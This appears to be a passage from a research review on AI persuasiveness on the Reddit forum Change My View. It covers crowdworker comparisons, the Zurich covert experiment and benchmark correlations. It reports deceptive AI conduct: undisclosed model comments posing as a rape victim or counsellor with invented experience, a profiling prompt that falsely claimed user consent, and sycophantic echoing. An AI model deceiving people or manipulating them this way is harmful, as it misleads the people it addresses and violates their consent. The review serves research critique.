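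The figures for other signals are less dependable. The researchers report that the odds of expressing emotional or practical support were more than six times higher for models than for winning human replies. But in an appendix, they report that two of the three models were slightly less likely to express support than forum users in general. Both results can be true only if winning replies contain far less support than ordinary ones, and the researchers do not mention such a difference.

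Dönmez and Falenska also checked whether replies echoed the signals in the post, for example by answering an appeal to knowledge with more knowledge. Human replies that did this were somewhat more likely to win a delta. GPT-3.5-turbo echoed knowledge, similarity and support even more often than winning human replies did. The researchers call this sycophantic and suggest that it could make the model's arguments more convincing. However, challengers who pay close attention to a post may both echo its signals and argue better, so the echoing itself may not be what persuades people.

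### Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies

For 100 of the posts, Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers in the United States a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo next to a human reply that had won a delta. Three people judged each pair. They saw the replies in random order and weren't told how the original discussion had ended. In 83 cases, at least two of the three thought the model's reply was more likely to change the OP's view.

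The social signals do not seem to explain this preference. The researchers chose the pairs so that half of the human replies expressed knowledge and half expressed trust, while the model replies expressed either trust alone or both trust and knowledge. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to about the same extent in every combination.

The crowdworkers' own opinions seem to have mattered more. In 42 cases, the majority agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of these they also picked that reply as more persuasive. OpenAI's evaluators may have had the same tendency, in which case a model could raise its score by writing things that most people already believe. But agreement explains only part of the result, because in the other 58 cases, where the crowdworkers agreed with both replies or with neither, they still chose the model's reply 49 times.

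The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Here, a version of GPT-3.5 beat human replies counted as successful 83 percent of the time, yet GPT-3.5 scored only 50.2 against OpenAI's human baseline. The format accounts for some of the gap, because the crowdworkers could not declare a tie. The selection of human replies may account for more. When a challenger won a delta, Dönmez and Falenska counted all of that person's earlier comments in the same line of discussion as winning ones. Some of the human texts may therefore have been follow-ups from the middle of a conversation, which would look weak beside a self-contained argument. The researchers sampled replies of varying lengths but did not match lengths within each pair, and they acknowledge that length may have affected the choice.

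The human replies in these pairs had helped change an OP's mind, but no OP ever read the model's replies, so the study cannot confirm whether the crowdworkers were right that the model would have done better. As Dönmez and Falenska point out, crowdworkers can only speculate about what would persuade someone else, and researchers can no longer ask the OPs, who wrote their posts more than ten years ago.

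## The University of Zurich's live experiment on the forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted model-written comments on CMV without disclosing the AI, and counted the deltas that OPs awarded them. The only account of the results is the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, because the researchers abandoned the full paper after an outcry.

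### From a new post to a model's comment

The researchers' software first dropped posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest point at which the training data of one of their models ended. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and readability:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
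- **Personalization:** the models also received the OP's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the OP's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the comments in the first two conditions. For every post, the software produced 16 drafts, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A member of the team reviewed each comment for harmful content.

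The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 were still on the forum when the researchers analyzed the results.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Models, Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Models, Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People (root replies only) | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The experiment assigned posts to conditions at random, so the three model conditions are fairly easy to compare. Giving the models the OP's age or politics made no clear difference. The gap between the top two rows is 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The model trained on past winners did only about half as well as the others, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The training may have hurt its performance, but this condition also excluded Claude and Llama, so the choice of models could be the reason.

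The experiment did not randomly assign posts to be answered by a person or a model. The comparison between the two, which made headlines, is therefore observational, like most research on CMV.

### Why the human rate is so low

The human figure pools all root replies, so a post with 90 of them counts nine times as much as a post with 10. The models wrote about one comment per post, so each post counts about equally in their figure. Suppose two posts draw 10 and 90 root replies, and each OP awards one delta. The pooled human rate is 2 in 100, or 2 percent. A program of average skill that answered each post once would have a 1 in 10 chance of a delta on the first and a 1 in 90 chance on the second, which averages 5.6 percent. It would look almost three times as persuasive as the human commenters, even though it argued no better.

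Comparing each model comment with the human replies to the same post would solve this problem, but the researchers do not report doing so. They do report that their results were similar across topics and levels of readability. Screening the posts may also have helped the models. If the human figure includes replies to posts about current events, and OPs hold those views more firmly, people had a harder task than the models did.

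The models also had the advantage of commenting early. This is the only one of these differences the researchers report adjusting for. They say the models still did better after controlling for the time between post and comment, but they give no adjusted rates. Time is also an imperfect substitute for the order of comments, since a comment posted after 15 minutes might be the first on one post and the twelfth on another.

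Length probably favoured the models too. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. The median comment had 226 words, and half of the comments had between 200 and 256. The political scientist Kevin Munger objects in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the Zurich researchers did not control for effort, since very few people on the forum will write as much as a model can.

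Whether the models' extra length is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question. It is a confounder when judging whether models argue better than people, but part of what makes them effective when judging the danger of propaganda, since anyone flooding a forum would get the extra words almost for free. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show how much length can matter in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI beat expert persuaders in live conversations, but after coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. The result applies only loosely to CMV, because speed in a conversation is different from an early place in a thread.

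Follow-up replies, by contrast, favored the human commenters. The researchers counted a human root reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, so a challenger could fail at first and succeed on the third attempt. Taken literally, the rule credits the root reply even when somebody else's comment won the delta. The archived model comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever returned to answer an objection. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments, so the archive is incomplete, and some of the missing comments may be follow-ups.

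Comments that were never meant to persuade would lower the human rate, but counting only root replies removes most of them. The researchers treat all root replies as attempts to persuade, though some are clarifying questions. Even if half were questions and none led to a delta, leaving them out would only double the human rate, to 5.4 percent.

The researchers also ranked the models against individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. The Personalization condition had a higher success rate than 99.4 percent of these users and 98.2 percent of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". The percentile does seem to understate how persuasive people are if they hold conversations, though Munger goes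 too far in calling it "completely meaningless". The researchers divided the number of a user's comments that won a delta by the total number of that user's comments, apparently including follow-ups. Someone who writes four comments in each discussion and persuades one OP in five, a higher share than any model condition achieved, would therefore have a success rate of only 5 percent.

### The posts that disappeared

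Munger's most serious objection is that the researchers dropped 583 posts. Dropping cases because of something that happened after the comment was posted can bias a result, and Munger thinks this could explain the whole effect. For example, if moderators removed posts whose OPs never answered anyone, the remaining posts would come from unusually responsive people.

If the three conditions were about the same size, the published rates imply roughly 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if no OP of a deleted post had awarded a delta, the models would have won 70 on 1,061 posts, or 6.6 percent. This is still more than twice the human rate, so leaving out deleted posts cannot by itself explain the models' whole advantage. It might explain the advantage of the Community Aligned condition, whose rate would fall to about 4 percent. The researchers do not say whether they also left deleted posts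 out of the human figure. If they did, including them would lower that rate too.

The 6.6 percent is a worst case, but it is not far from the figure for a program of average skill in the example of the two posts. Deletions, crowded threads and early arrival could together account for much of the models' lead. The models were very unlikely to be worse than the average person who replies on CMV, but it is unclear whether they were better than a person who writes 226 careful words within 15 minutes.

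### A verdict from the person concerned

The experiment's great advantage over the other tests of model writing on CMV is that the people whose views were at stake judged the arguments. Munger calls it OpenAI's experiment moved into the field. But unlike OpenAI's evaluators, the Zurich OPs were defending their own views and did not know that a researcher was watching.

The OPs' request for counterarguments also limits how far the result extends. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. The Zurich accounts concealed who was writing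 but were openly trying to persuade, so they resemble the open conversation more than the quiet chatbot.

Many of the comments contained invented experience, which makes it harder to tell what persuaded the OPs. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive, and it labeled 42.9 percent of the comments as claiming an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. Some claims were mundane. In a reply about who should have a say in a democracy, one account claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. A person without such experience would have to lie or find another argument, so Munger complains that the researchers did not control for truth either. If invented experience helps, it inflated the models' rate, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether these comments won more deltas. They could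 not compare the experiment's conditions, because the archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

### The dispute over consent

Some of the experiment's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the CMV Mod Team (2025) told the forum in *META* on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had guessed users' personal characteristics from their posting history, and had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

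According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for the model that did the guessing falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and said the model should not worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers defended the study by pointing out that people come to CMV to hear arguments against their views. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They apologised for breaking them. The first point is partly reasonable, since an OP who asks strangers for counterarguments accepts that they will try to be persuasive. But OPs had not agreed to be profiled or to answer a made-up story of sexual abuse. The check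 for harm is also a weak defence, because that story passed it.

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to oppose publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said it could not forbid publication and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the risks were "minimal". Its ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left in September and begun the study only afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical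 research boundaries*.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then offered a fuller apology, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The adjusted rates and the details of the human baseline therefore remain unpublished, though they could settle several of the doubts about the result.

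### What changed on the forum and for research

The forum already banned undisclosed AI before the experiment. Afterward, the moderators asked the university to require researchers to get permission from a platform's moderators before interacting with its users. The university's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Researchers can still do observational studies of the forum. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who contact them beforehand.

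Some researchers feared that the experiment could also harm other research and the forum itself. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, warned that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether CMV users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

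The researchers had reported that no user suggested AI was behind their comments. This is weaker evidence that the comments passed as human than it seems, because CMV's Rule 3 discourages such accusations. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that the rule did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts there. Reddit's own systems were better than its users at spotting the accounts. Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts itself. If it removed some of them, along with their comments, while the experiment was still running, some OPs may never have seen the models' arguments, which would have lowered the models' success rate.

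Alpert and Adams also suggest that some of the OPs may have been language models. Nobody knows how many, but the possibility makes recent CMV discussions a less reliable record of how people persuade each other. Researchers still use deltas as such a record, as Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh did in January 2026. Anyone collecting discussions from the months of the experiment can exclude the accounts in the released archive, but not undisclosed bots. The Winning Arguments corpus does not have this problem because it predates language models that could write such replies.

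## What the scores show about models' understanding of persuasion

Language models are much better at writing persuasive replies on CMV than at judging whether a reply persuaded the OP. OpenAI's raters put several models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies, and the model-written comments in the Zurich experiment won deltas far more often than the average human reply. But when Chen and colleagues asked eight models whether human replies had changed the OP's mind, the best model was right only 59 percent of the time.

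At least four explanations are possible. Writing and judging may be different skills. The outcome may depend on a particular reader about whom the model has almost no information. Deltas may be too unreliable for anyone to predict. Or the models may rely on the wrong features of a reply. More than one explanation may be true, but different experimental results would support each.

### Why a good writer can be a poor judge

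If writing and judging were different skills, the best judges among the models would often not be the best writers. The CMV studies can't test this because they have mostly used different models for the two tasks. The Zurich experiment combined them by having a language model choose each comment from 16 drafts. If the researchers had posted a randomly chosen draft under half of the posts, comparing the deltas from each half would have shown whether the model's choices made the comments more persuasive.

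On CMV, models wrote persuasive arguments much better than their scores for judging them would suggest. Some researchers have assumed that the two skills go together. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models as judges to learn about their persuasive abilities without experimenting on people. It used debates, votes and user traits from another debate site. The models had to tell strong arguments from weak ones, predict people's stances from their beliefs and demographics, and work out how much an argument would appeal to someone with particular traits. They did about as well as people, and the combined predictions of several models beat people.

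Part of the gap comes from the scoring. OpenAI compares a model's replies with people's replies, many of which may be ordinary. When a model judges replies, its answers are compared with what happened, and nobody knows how often a person would judge correctly. If people also scored about 59 percent on the same replies, the models would be average judges and good writers, and the gap would be much less puzzling.

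A model also has more freedom when it writes replies than when it judges them. Suppose it has learned only that concrete examples make a reply more persuasive. It can put six examples into every reply it writes, but it will often be unable to tell which of two human replies to the same post is more persuasive, because both may contain the same number of examples. A model could therefore write well and judge poorly even if it uses the same knowledge for both.

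### How high a judge could score

Nobody could score 100 percent, because chance helps decide which reply wins. Suppose one reply would persuade 4 percent of the OPs who hold a view and another would persuade 2 percent, and a judge knows both figures exactly. If only one of them wins a delta, the probability that it is the stronger reply is

(0.04 × 0.98) / (0.04 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.96) ≈ 0.67.

This judge could be right 90 percent of the time only if the stronger reply were about nine times as persuasive as the weaker one. A score in the sixties could therefore be close to the highest possible.

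General-purpose models do not seem to have reached the limit of accuracy on Tan and colleagues' pairs. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, trained a neural network that processes each sentence of a reply in order, with a label for how it relates to the one before, such as cause or concession. Combined with Tan and colleagues' overlap features, the network picked the winner in 69.0 percent of pairs based on the opening replies and 71.9 percent based on whole exchanges. The table compares results on the opening replies.

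| Predictor | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, asked directly | Arnaudo and colleagues | 56.9% |
| Word count | Arnaudo and colleagues | 59.3% |
| Text embeddings with a regression | Arnaudo and colleagues | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of 29 features with a regression | Arnaudo and colleagues | 62.6% |
| Overlap features | Hidey and McKeown | 65.2% |
| Neural network with overlap features | Hidey and McKeown | 69.0% |

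The table shows that the texts contain enough information to pick the winner about 69 percent of the time, but it isn't a fair ranking of methods because Arnaudo and colleagues trained their programs on only 400 pairs, far fewer than the corpus provides. The best result from Chen and colleagues would be roughly 62 percent if converted to pairs. The network may have used length or traces of timing, so its score doesn't show that it understood the arguments. Testing it on replies cut to equal length would show how much of its advantage came from length.

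The network's score also limits how much noise in the deltas can explain. Suppose the record names the wrong winner in a share *e* of pairs, and a judge would pick the true winner with probability *t*. If the errors are unrelated to anything in the texts, the judge will agree with the record with probability

*e* + *t*(1 − 2*e*).

A perfect judge would miss only the pairs where the record is wrong, so the network's 69 percent implies that the record is wrong in at most about 31 percent of pairs, leaving aside sampling error. Even with that much noise, GPT-5.4 mini's 56.9 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of only 68 percent. If the record were wrong in 10 percent of pairs, its true accuracy would be about 59 percent. Noise probably lowers every score somewhat, but GPT-5.4 mini would not be an excellent judge even without it.

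If models did much better on clear-cut deltas, a larger role for noise would be more plausible. To test this, researchers could use the explanations OPs must give to sort deltas into the reversals, modifications and concessions that Freeborn and colleagues distinguish. If models recognised most of the replies that led to reversals but were near chance on concessions, many of their apparent errors would come from labels that count a small concession as a success.

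Human scores would be more useful than these calculations, but they are scarce. Hidey and McKeown report that their network outperformed novice humans on the same data. The military reservists who rated comments for Guo and colleagues scored winning comments about a quarter of a point higher than the others, which allows another rough comparison. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a reservist would have preferred the winner in about 57 percent of random pairings, almost the same as GPT-5.4 mini's score. The comments the reservists rated were not matched for topic or length, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

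The novices' and reservists' scores don't show how well an informed person could do. Measuring that would require testing experienced CMV users, with some seeing only the two replies and others also seeing the earlier discussion and the OP's past posts. No such scores appear to have been published. If these users reached 75 percent, the models' results would look poor. If they stayed near 62 percent even with all this information, the models would be about as good as experts, and the network's extra accuracy would probably come from patterns that people don't notice.

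### What knowing the reader adds

The same argument can persuade one person and leave another unmoved. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) measured this by asking people for their views on subjects such as abortion and gun control before and after they read an argument. They found small but reliable differences between people. Those who began near the middle changed their views more than those with extreme views, by an average of 0.51 points compared with 0.43. Personality also mattered. Conscientious people, for example, responded more to emotional exchanges taken from online debates.

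If the OP's individual tastes explain the low scores, information about the OP should raise them. Chen and colleagues gave their models no such information, because the Winning Arguments corpus doesn't include it. Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, had already collected it by downloading what OPs and challengers had written elsewhere on Reddit. From this they estimated three things about each person:

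- interests, from the subreddits where the person posted
- beliefs, from how positively the person wrote about topics with a Wikipedia article
- personality traits, from the kinds of words in the first 1,000 words of the person's posts

They tested these on a new collection of CMV discussions up to September 2017, choosing winning and losing comments of similar length. Word count was almost useless for telling them apart, with 51.9 percent accuracy. A program using only the words of the comments was right 57.7 percent of the time, and adding all three kinds of information about the people raised this to 61.1 percent. On Tan and colleagues' older corpus, the best version improved from 60.4 to 61.8 percent.

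Even this small gain may not come from information about the OP. The program also received information about the challenger, so it could have learned which challengers tend to argue well. Information about the OP helps in choosing between two replies to the same OP only if it shows which kinds of argument that person prefers, because a general willingness to change one's mind makes both replies more likely to succeed. A fairer test would give the predictor either the OP's real history or a random user's. If accuracy rose only with the real history, the improvement would have to come from information about the OP.

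The OP's history was more useful for predicting whether the OP would award any delta. Using only the words of the post, the program reached an AUC of 0.52 on the new collection, which is close to guessing. Tan and colleagues' human annotators had also performed at chance on a similar question. Personality traits alone gave an AUC of 0.62, but no single trait was responsible. Of the five main traits, agreeableness had the strongest correlation with the outcome, at only 0.075.

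This helps a forecaster more than it would have helped the models Chen and colleagues tested, because every OP in their data had awarded a delta.

On matched pairs, Hidey and McKeown's network scored 67.5 percent from the opening replies alone and only 67.7 percent when it also processed the OP's post. The network may not have used the post well, because adding overlap features, which compare the post with the reply, raised the score to 69.0 percent. Still, most of what the network could predict came from the replies.

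The evidence so far suggests that readers differ in how easily they change their minds, but not that their individual tastes explain most of the models' errors. But the 2020 methods were crude, and a current language model could extract far more information from someone's past posts than a word-counting program can. No published test appears to measure how much this would improve predictions of deltas.

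### Features that models misjudge

If models attend to the wrong features, reweighting the features should make them more accurate. Arnaudo and colleagues found roughly this with GPT-5.4 mini. A regression that combined the model's ratings predicted the winners better than the model's direct answers did. The model could apparently detect useful qualities in a reply but combined them badly when it gave a verdict.

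Some of this improvement may come from length, because several of the ratings probably rise with it. The regression scored about three points higher than word count, which is within the margin of error. So much of the model's problem may be that it gave length too little weight, which is not really a failure to understand arguments.

Unlike real OPs, the models that Chen and colleagues tested favoured replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. The models' verdicts also depended on how varied a reply's vocabulary was and how many paragraphs it had. Neither made a clear difference to OPs, but the models gave far more verdicts, which makes weak patterns easier to detect.

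These are correlations, and replies that repeat the post's words may differ in other ways. Researchers could test the effect of shared vocabulary by rewriting each reply to use more of the post's words while keeping its argument the same. If the models then accepted more replies but people did not, the models would be responding to wording that has little to do with persuasion.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to improve the scores by combining models. Averaging helps when models make different errors, as they apparently did on the debates that Rescala and colleagues used. On CMV, the models agreed with one another more than with the OPs, so a majority vote might repeat the same errors.

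### Whether the models remember the threads

The discussions in the Winning Arguments corpus date from 2013 to 2015, and researchers have been able to download them since 2016. Many models' training data probably includes some of them. A model that had memorized the outcomes could score well without evaluating the arguments.

The low scores are themselves evidence against much memorisation. If a model remembered a share *m* of the outcomes and guessed the rest, its accuracy on balanced data would be

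*m* + (1 − *m*)/2.

GPT-5.4 mini judged 53.6 percent of single replies correctly, which would make *m* about 7 percent. For the best model in the study by Chen and colleagues, *m* would be about 18 percent. These are upper estimates, since they assume the models had no ability to judge arguments. Memory would make the low scores harder to explain, because without it the models would have scored even lower.

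Arnaudo and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-5.4 mini was relying on memory when they asked it about the same 1,600 replies with and without naming the forum. It judged 185 replies correctly with one version of the prompt but not the other, and 184 the other way around. The difference in accuracy was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.4 to +2.3.

This result rules out a large effect of naming the forum, but not every kind of memorization. A post's wording alone might trigger a memorized outcome, in which case naming the forum would add nothing. Larger models may also have memorized more than GPT-5.4 mini. A stronger test would compare a model's scores on discussions from before and after its training ended. If the model relies on memorization, its scores should be lower on the newer discussions, although changes in the forum and undisclosed AI replies could also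 affect the comparison.

Memory of old threads may also have helped the models in OpenAI's test, but it can't explain the Zurich results in the same way, because the models there answered new posts. They could still have reused arguments from older discussions of the same subject, as a well-read human commenter would.

### Nine tests of persuasion, fifteen models

If a CMV score measured a general ability to persuade, models that did well on it should also do well on other persuasion tests. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) looked for this kind of agreement among other persuasion tests. They adapted nine published automated methods and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

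In one of the nine tasks, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it rewrites a text to be more persuasive, argues for a false claim, or plays a con artist asking for money. The tasks include OpenAI's con-artist and secret-codeword tests but not its Change My View test, which relies on human raters. None of the scoring methods uses deltas, and the task descriptions don't mention CMV data.

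The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If two tests place *n* models in order without ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two places, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. One of the nine methods ranked the models too inconsistently between two halves of its questions, so the researchers based their main results on the other eight. The average correlation between two of these was only 0.25. With fifteen models, a model's places in two such rankings typically differ by about five, compared with six if the rankings were unrelated. Correcting for measurement error raised the average only to 0.29.

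The tests were consistent mainly in giving the smallest models low scores. Among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation between tests was 0.35. Among the five most advanced models it was 0.00, so which of them looked most persuasive could depend on the test.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests but last on the codeword test, where it refused to play. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Models can also decline less openly. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected them in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it persuaded its target 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent for all models. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to manipulate, even if it is able to.

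Scores on the five tests of honest argument were more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.56 on average. Writing a CMV reply is most like these tests, so a model's CMV score might give some idea of its scores on them. But Dementaviciute and colleagues found that much of the difference between honest and manipulative tests disappeared once they accounted for general ability. Stronger models may simply do better at most tasks they don't refuse.

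The rankings may also agree partly because the researchers used the same two OpenAI models wherever a test needed a simulated listener or a judge. The CMV results suggest that models share preferences that real OPs do not, so tests of this kind might agree closely because they measure how well a model writes what other models like.

### Persuading without knowing the listener

Experiments on real people provide a better comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

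The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. No human persuader did better than the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

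Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, so claims did not have to be true to help. The number of claims is a likely explanation but not a proven one, because nobody randomly assigned it on its own, and limiting the AI also changed its speed and message length.

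Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may itself suggest a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being that argument. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With 37 claims, it is 85 percent. A persuader could succeed this often without knowing which claim would work on whom.

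This would explain much of the gap between writing and judging on CMV. A model writing a reply can include several objections and let the OP find the convincing one, but a model judging two human replies has to predict which objection that particular OP will care about. Longer replies did tend to win more deltas. In the Zurich experiment, giving the models guesses about the OP's age, politics and other characteristics made no clear difference, but those guesses were a poor substitute for knowing the person.

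The human persuaders did not gain much from focusing on the listener either. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to questions and stories when facts seemed unlikely to work.

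Still, persuasiveness does not depend only on the number of claims. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of only four or five. Yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made about 12. They may have picked claims that suited the person they were talking to, or persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't capture.

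The study shows that supplying more information gave the AI an advantage, but the AI may also have adapted to its listeners, since it could respond to what they wrote over several turns. Researchers could separate these effects by having the AI send some people arguments written for them and others the same number of arguments written for somebody else. If both kinds persuaded equally well, understanding the listener would have added little.

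The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. OPs usually award deltas during the discussion, so a model that wins many deltas may likewise change what people think that day but have much less effect on what they think a year later.
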